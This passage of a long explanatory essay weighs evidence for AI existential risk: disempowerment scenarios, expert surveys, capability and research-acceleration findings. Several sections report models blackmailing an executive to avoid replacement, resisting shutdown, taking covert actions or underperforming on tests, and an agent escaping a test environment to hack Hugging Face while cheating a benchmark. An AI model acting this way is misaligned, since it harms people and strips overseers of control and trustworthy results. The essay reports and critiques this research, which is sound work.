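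This is evidence that AI can do much of the work in an attack, but people still chose the targets, so it supports warnings about misuse much more than warnings about takeover. It also doesn't show that AI can black out a continent, because it doesn't include an attack that extreme.

Biased decisions and deepfake fraud are also documented, and Saeri and colleagues describe both as already harming people daily. The pathogen and the takeover remain possibilities. Researchers have seen AI systems learn the wrong goal, which is one ingredient of a takeover, but most of the others are missing.

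### When small harms accumulate

Kasirzadeh thinks the usual distinction between near-term harms and speculative catastrophes obscures how the first could lead to the second. She uses "decisive" for the familiar scenario in which a superintelligence with the wrong goal causes a sudden, large-scale disaster. In her alternative, "accumulative" scenario, smaller harms build up over years and weaken the systems people depend on, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

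The mechanism is like a failure in a power grid, where one station fails, its load moves to others, and they fail too. Kasirzadeh applies this to connected economic, political and military systems. A mistake by one AI system can spread when other systems rely on its output. Some effects also reinforce themselves. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions further. As these effects accumulate, a modest shock could do damage that once would have required a huge one.

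She illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrust hampers efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

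None of this requires superintelligence. Most of the conditions that make the blackout so destructive are ones people normally call near-term harms.

The main objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or preventing recovery. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. This connectedness explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic is an awkward example because societies recovered from it. Grey and Segerie mention an earlier analysis that found a collapse without recovery possible but extremely unlikely.

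Another objection is that so many interacting harms would be too complicated to predict. Kasirzadeh thinks this is a reason to monitor them, much as financial regulators watch for risks that could bring down the whole banking system. But regulators would need to know what level of damage is dangerous, and she leaves that to future work. She also allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that is not existential. That version is much easier to defend because it doesn't require showing that recovery is impossible.

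### Losing influence without a collapse

Institutions break down in Kasirzadeh's scenario. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a future in which institutions keep functioning, perhaps better than ever, but no longer serve people.

The argument starts from why economies and governments serve human interests at all. One reason is that people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems can't run without people. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies need workers, so they pay wages, and workers spend those wages on things they want. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse to shoot.

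If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, those reasons disappear, even if no AI system tries to seize power. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. People will stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so fewer people will be able to do them. Governments will face similar pressure from rival countries. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, where rulers need less from their citizens and have less reason to listen to them. The comparison is imperfect, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is.

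If governments taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that they would depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on them for taxes. More generally, they argue that companies, states and culture can't be relied on to keep one another in check, because influence over one can be used to change the others for the worse.

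In the milder outcome, people are comfortable, or even rich, but have little say in what happens. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't meet their basic needs, and humanity may die out. Kulveit and colleagues consider permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe in either case. They don't think making each AI system do what its designers intend would be enough to prevent it, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

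Gradual loss of control is hard to place in the table of five cases. It would begin with ordinary job losses and could end with extinction, and people might never actually decide to give up control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as unintentional and lists the entity responsible as "variable".

The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most direct objection. If wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, and those owners will be human. Even if AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it. Many people might lose their influence, but the few dozen who run the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep theirs, and honest AI advisers could warn them in time. The essay's guess is that total disempowerment in a world where engineers have solved alignment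 is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond.

This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it is less reassuring for everyone outside the few dozen. If their rule were oppressive and permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe by the definitions Ord and Greaves discuss. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which models how much leverage people keep as AI improves, similarly argues that if AI remains a tool, the problem becomes how much the people who control it care about everyone else. Ownership also depends on a state that protects property, and the state is among the institutions Kulveit and colleagues expect to change.

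*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more hopeful about politics because it expects that people would still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute money. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that elections could continue while AI systems wrote and carried out laws that neither voters nor politicians understood. The disagreement is about whether voting would still give people power over a state that no longer needed them. There's no direct evidence either way, since every society so far has needed human work.

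Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse and treat people as onlookers. But people who feel threatened by a technology organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

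Jedlička is right that resistance gets too little attention in both accounts. But resistance can fail, and he acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to make revolt harder than in the past. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

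### Twenty-four risks on one scale

To compare near-term and catastrophic risks directly, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI that pursues its own goals. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The results came out in June 2026.

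For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if governments and companies added no new safeguards. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for "dangerous capabilities", a category that covers AI able to deceive people, develop weapons, hack computers or copy itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%. The figure for AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals was about 17%.

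The gap between two risks also depends on whether we compare their average severity or their chance of being catastrophic. On the shared scale, the experts gave false information an average severity of 3.44 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.49 for dangerous capabilities. But they gave false information a 12.8% chance of being catastrophic, much lower than for dangerous capabilities.

"Catastrophic" covered a huge range. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would financial losses of $100 billion, or harm to democracy or privacy on a comparable scale. Hurricane Katrina would have passed the financial threshold, by Carlsmith's figure for its cost. The two numerical thresholds are equivalent only if a human life is worth $100,000. Because there was no higher level, a loss of $100 billion and the extinction of humanity would receive the same rating.

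So 21.5% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction, which AI researchers have estimated directly in other surveys. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Adding up the 18 figures would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe either, because the same event could count under several categories. An AI-assisted pathogen, for instance, belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

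The panel's recruitment is another reason for caution. Saeri and colleagues emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, advertised through professional networks, and let people nominate themselves on a public form. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through a colleague's nomination, 163 completed the survey. Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. People who choose such work, and then volunteer for a long survey about it, are probably more worried than AI experts in general. About 79% of the panellists came from Europe or North America. Many are also authors on the published study, although the core team that designed the study and analysed the results reports no competing interests.

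Participants rated the severity of a risk only if they said they had expertise in it. This gave the ratings some basis in knowledge, but people who specialise in a danger may also be especially alarmed by it. Different people also rated different risks, which makes the ranking less reliable. While 120 participants claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, only 34 claimed it in environmental harm.

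The comparison between the study's two scenarios avoids some of these problems, because the same experts rated both. When they assumed that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, their estimates of severity fell for all 24 risks. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify those efforts, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

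## How much of the argument has been observed in real AI systems?

Saeri and colleagues collected expert opinion, but researchers can also check several premises of the extinction argument by observing AI systems. By December 2026 there was strong evidence that AI could beat the best humans at some important tasks. The evidence that AI speeds up AI research came mostly from one company, and the evidence of misaligned goals was plentiful but hard to interpret.

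### What the machines can do

Carlsmith's first premise calls for systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *Live Science*'s *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and a computer checked it. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In early December, according to *GeekRadar*'s *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), another OpenAI model disproved the smooth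 four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

Breaking codes is closer to the kind of power the argument is about, because codes protect bank accounts and the software that runs power stations. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in July the company's model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The attack endangered no one, because HAWK was not yet in use.

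People have also used AI for very long programming jobs. *404 Media* reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) that by October hobbyists were using it to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a task that used to take teams of volunteers years.

A computer can check a proof or compare a rebuilt game with the original, so AI agents can try thousands of things and keep what works. Nobody has a checker like that for running a government or winning a war. Across a wider range of work, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the failure rate of AI agents at roughly one attempt in three, though most of the results above are more recent. Machines have clearly passed the best humans in some important fields, but it is much less clear how far this extends to work with no quick test of success.

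### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that make the next improvement arrive sooner. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for this effect at Anthropic. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small team studied data on models, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and they tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

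The estimated doubling is uncertain. The factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included. Outsiders can't redo the analysis. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw it.

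Anthropic told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets the threshold if it progresses at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

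This evidence changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

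They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, previously gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also estimates a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

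Lifland and colleagues take METR's estimate to mean that AI multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7, which fits 80% of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). This is a much bigger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power and waiting for experiments to finish. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

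Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because most of them draw on information about Anthropic, including METR's estimate, employees' reports of how much AI helps them, and the company's chart of how much of its research AI does. The employees' reports are especially doubtful. Ryan Greenblatt, in an essay listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, wrote that he would radically shorten his own forecasts if an Anthropic model had "actually" made the company's staff four times as productive. Lifland and colleagues say that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the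 main conclusion.

Google looked for the same effect in its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. *Decrypt* reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

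About six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not say the process runs without people.

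The October finding and Kavukcuoglu's remark can both be true if "self-improvement" means any help with design, training data or debugging, since such help can save staff time without making the whole process much faster. But self-improvement being a "major factor" in faster releases is hard to reconcile with a finding of no significant acceleration, unless something changed in the autumn. Kavukcuoglu was also promoting his company's products, and he gave no measurement that would resolve the discrepancy.

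METR's assessment deserves more weight because outsiders made it, but it covers only one company, and a single doubling does not amount to an intelligence explosion. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though this doesn't show that it will happen.

### Models that disobey in experiments

According to the argument, faster progress is dangerous only if the resulting systems have goals that people didn't intend. Since 2025, researchers have produced many examples of models acting as if they had such goals.

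In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies control of email at a fictional firm. A model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it. The models almost never did harm when nobody threatened to replace them and their assigned goals didn't conflict with the firm's plans.

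Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of the nonprofit Palisade Research, studied shutdown more directly in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they had finished. Several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to complete the task, even when explicitly instructed to allow it. The rate reached 97% in the most extreme case, and it varied a great deal with the wording of the instructions and their position in the prompt.

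A third experiment looked for deception. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) tested OpenAI models in more than 180 situations for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The o3 model took covert actions in about 13% of cases.

These results resemble what Bostrom and Omohundro predicted, particularly the resistance to shutdown, since staying on was useful for finishing the assigned task.

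### The Hugging Face break-in

The warnings about rogue agents that spread in September 2026 had a real incident behind them. In mid-July, an agent running on OpenAI models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026). The company had been evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI but found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously".

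Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejects the word "rogue" for the agent, which was trying to do well on a cybersecurity benchmark by cheating. "It was asked to do something, and it did it", he told Stokel-Walker (2026) for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*.

This is a fair correction to headlines about a rebellion, but the incident is still relevant to the argument. Russell's imaginary cancer machine also does what somebody asked, and the harm comes from steps that nobody authorised. The agent at Hugging Face took such steps against a real company, though it was trying to get a better result on a test, not lasting power over anyone. One incident also isn't enough to show how often agents do this.

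Some of the alarm in September was about AI that improves itself. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accused it and his earlier employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", in a post quoted by Hopkins (2026) in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*. The evidence for that worry is the evidence on research speed, which doesn't depend on the break-in.

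### Are the experiments contrived?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Some of those researchers believed their apes were forming sentences, until closer study suggested that the animals were largely copying their trainers. The paper finds the same faults in the AI research: it relies too much on striking anecdotes, describes machines in overly human terms, and has no clear theory of what would count as scheming. According to the paper, many studies also lack proper control conditions, and in some, researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and then treat its obedience as a sign of bad intentions.

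Part of this criticism applies to the blackmail experiment. Lynch and colleagues did run a control, but they also put the affair and the planned replacement together in a small set of messages and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. A model trained on a lot of fiction might simply continue the story as such stories usually go. Lynch and colleagues said they knew of no case of this behaviour in real use.

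The models in the shutdown experiments may also have resisted because they were unsure which of two instructions took priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, re-examined an early version of the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The resistance disappeared when they told the models plainly that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task. Schlatter and colleagues later tried clearer instructions on more models, and some still interfered with shutdown, so ambiguity explains much of the effect but probably not all of it.

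Defenders reply that such tests have to be artificial, because their purpose is to find dangerous behaviour before it does damage. The reason for the behaviour may also matter less than critics suppose, since a model that uses its access to a company's email to blackmail someone harms that person even if it does so because the situation resembles a thriller.

Artificial tests may also make models look better than they are. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The runs may have differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't establish the cause. But Schoen and colleagues varied how much models reasoned about being tested, and found that this reasoning itself reduced covert actions.

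The 96% blackmail rate comes from a scenario that researchers built to draw out bad behaviour, so Summerfield and colleagues are right that it doesn't predict how often an office assistant will blackmail someone. Their criticism is less effective against the more modest claim that training has left some models with unwanted tendencies that appear under certain conditions. The argument for extinction also requires those tendencies to last, serve a consistent goal and grow more dangerous as the systems become more capable.

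### What training can fix

Developers can train much of this behaviour away, at least where they can measure it. Schoen and colleagues trained o3 to read and reason about rules against deception before acting, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being in a test, so it may have improved partly because it thought it was being tested.

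In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Although this training looked quite unlike the test, which measured the models' own behaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas, their misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised scores on that test but not on separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem solved.

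Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic by the end of the year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that only some kinds of training carry over, but nobody can yet rely on those kinds. In November 2025 an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had made a similar judgement about safeguards in general, noting that methods for training safer models had improved but that it was often uncertain how well they prevent harm.

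Companies therefore make a more limited claim for the models they release. Anthropic argued in 2025 that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) also read an unredacted version of Anthropic's similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought it generally presented its evidence clearly. These reviews apply to particular models, and companies have to make the case again as capabilities grow.

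### Loss of control and the untested premises

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. To escape human control permanently, a system would have to carry out long plans, avoid oversight and withstand attempts to stop it. Bengio and colleagues saw early signs of some of these abilities, but well below the level needed. They also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. These findings predate the break-in at Hugging Face and the year's largest results in mathematics.

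An AI system that could copy itself would be harder to switch off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that success on tests of the skills needed to do this had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years. The institute still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, and it had not seen models try to copy themselves unprompted.

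Carlsmith's later premises remain untested. No AI system has done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and no safe experiment could show whether a disaster on that scale would grow into permanent disempowerment. No one knows whether training methods that work on systems people can supervise will also work on a system smarter than its supervisors. The treacherous turn is especially hard to test. Researchers can compare how a model behaves when it classifies its situation as a test and when it doesn't, but none of the models they have studied could have won a conflict with humanity, so none has been in the situation that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about.

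The part of his third premise about people wanting to deploy dangerous systems is a partial exception. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards in May 2025, after the model had attempted blackmail in the company's own tests. Misbehaviour in a test evidently doesn't keep a useful model off the market. But Claude Opus 4 was too weak to take over anything, and a company might decide differently about a model that could.

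## How many AI researchers share the worry?

The two largest surveys of AI researchers asked different questions, so their results can both be true even though they seem to conflict. In one, half of the researchers put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5% or more. In the other, only 3.4% named existential risk as the thing that worried them most.

### A typical answer of 5%

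In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, invited everyone it could find who had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals the year before to take a survey. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for taking part. It reached 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports these people's answers. Each person got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question, about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

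| What people estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Chance that machines better than people at every task turn out "extremely bad", for example through extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

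The first three questions were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the 5%, like Carlsmith's, includes futures in which people survive.

The 10% in the second row is odd, because extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause. But different people answered the two questions, and many of them presumably picked round numbers, so a small difference in opinion can move the median a lot. When the share who say at least 10% goes from 47% to 51%, the median jumps from 5% to 10%.

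Researchers also disagree more than the median suggests. The mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

These answers are now three years old. The same respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, and OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey. Nobody knows whether events like that have changed the respondents' minds about extinction. The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and 2022, although the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. Another team asked 524 researchers a similar question in 2019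 and got a median of 2%.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and announced that the results were "coming soon", but in November 2026 Kauk was still using the 2023 answers for comparison. He asked 241 language models the first question, and their median answer was 10%. He doesn't treat this as an independent judgement, since the models were probably trained on published surveys of researchers.

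### Did the question produce the answer?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer AI Impacts' questions after reading them. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich said almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted careful analysis of particular risks rather than guesses. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, partly because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

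Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that knowing whether most AI researchers take the risk seriously is important, and that at least one survey should measure this. She adds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods that half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any mention of extinction.

Dietterich's point about the assumption applies only to the last question in the table. The other three don't require respondents to assume that such a machine will exist, and they drew similar answers, so the assumption can't explain the 5%.

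His broader complaint is harder to answer. People asked about extinction have to put a number on something they might never have raised themselves, and "5%" may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower numbers when they saw example odds for other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most people, but Grace and colleagues agree that AI researchers' answers are not a reliable forecast.

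Grace defends the survey by arguing that even rough guesses can refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the true median is 3% or 8%. The survey is good evidence that many researchers don't dismiss the risk, but it is a poor guide to how large the risk is.

The survey's results could still be skewed if worried people were more likely to respond. AI Impacts checked this by looking only at those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5%. Margaret Mitchell, of Hugging Face, correctly suspected that junior people were more likely to respond. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as authors in general. But 59% of these highly cited respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58%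 of all respondents.

People who left because they disliked the questions are a bigger problem, and we know from Dietterich that there were some. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Even if all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes no chance, which is an extreme assumption, the share of people giving such outcomes at least a 5% chance would fall only from 58% to about 49%. Much less is known about the thousands who never opened the survey.

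### What worries researchers most

Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed researchers who had recently published AI papers, asking, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that such questions treat researchers as if they had special access to the future, and hide the variety of their concerns.

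Of the 4,260 people in the final dataset, 3,718 wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Alignment and control made up 4.0%, and existential risk 3.4%. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls this "a clear corrective to the media hype" about extinction.

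The 3.4% depends partly on how the team defined its categories. A researcher who wrote about keeping advanced AI under human control might have been thinking of extinction without using the word. Two smaller categories, advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%), are also closely related. Together with existential risk and alignment, they cover at most 10.4% of researchers, or less if some answers were in more than one category. At 10.4%, they would be about as common as malicious use. Malicious use might also include people who fear an engineered pandemic, but Karanam says that few respondents described a specific misuse, so it is impossible to tell.

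The responses on misinformation show how much the form of the question matters. When AI Impacts asked how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Eight months later, only 8.8% of UCL respondents named misinformation. The difference comes from the questions rather than a change in opinion, because AI Impacts let respondents express concern about every scenario, whereas UCL asked them to name only one. So although only 3.4% of UCL respondents named existential risk, the others didn't necessarily dismiss it, just as the 95.5% who didn't name bias may still be concerned about it.

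### Why give extinction 5% and name something else?

A researcher can think that AI might end in catastrophe and still worry more about fake videos, because they are already common and the researcher may be able to do something about them.

The AI Impacts respondents seem to have thought this way. When Grace and colleagues ranked 11 scenarios by how many respondents chose "extreme concern", false information came first, and a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong came only seventh. The survey that produced the 5% therefore found the same top worry among researchers as UCL's did.

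This ordering would surprise anyone who, like Bostrom, weighs risks by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, and it is hard to see how misinformation could cause as much expected harm. Researchers may not decide what to worry about this way, or many of them may not mean the 5% literally. Neither team asked, so we can't tell from the surveys.

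Concern also varies with expectations about the technology. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who agreed wrote about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Even among those who thought AGI inevitable, very few put these worries first.

The UCL sample also has weaknesses. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people without offering payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the analysis included about 4% of those invited. They acknowledge that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. For the comparison with AI Impacts, the different questions matter more than the low response rate, because no plausible difference between the two samples would explain the gap between 86% and 8.8%.

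### Asking people who already worry

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, surveyed people due to attend. They asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and 59 people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the AI researchers' median. The question covered every cause of extinction, not only AI, but this probably explains little of the gap between the two groups.

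Most of the difference in estimates between existential risk conferences and the wider field probably comes from who attends. Suppose that 60 out of 100 researchers put the risk at 1%, 25 put it at 10% and 15 put it at 50%. The median estimate is 1%. Now suppose that a researcher's chance of making a career in existential risk is proportional to their estimate. About 70% of those who do will put the risk at 50%, so the median at their conferences will be 50%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

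An audience at a Harvard event about AI's existential risk was even more worried. Before the event, their median answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts was in the 40–60% range, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues probably has a milder version of the same selection bias.

The 25% figure can't represent expert opinion in general, because almost nobody who thinks the risk is negligible would have attended the summit. The attendees could still be right. People who study a danger full time may know more about it, and people who think AI is very dangerous may avoid a career in building it, which would make ordinary AI researchers too optimistic as a group.

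Even the people at the summit didn't set their priorities by probability alone. Forty-three of the 59 wanted their community to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, the group leaned slightly towards putting less effort into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, perhaps because it already gets so much of their attention.

### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

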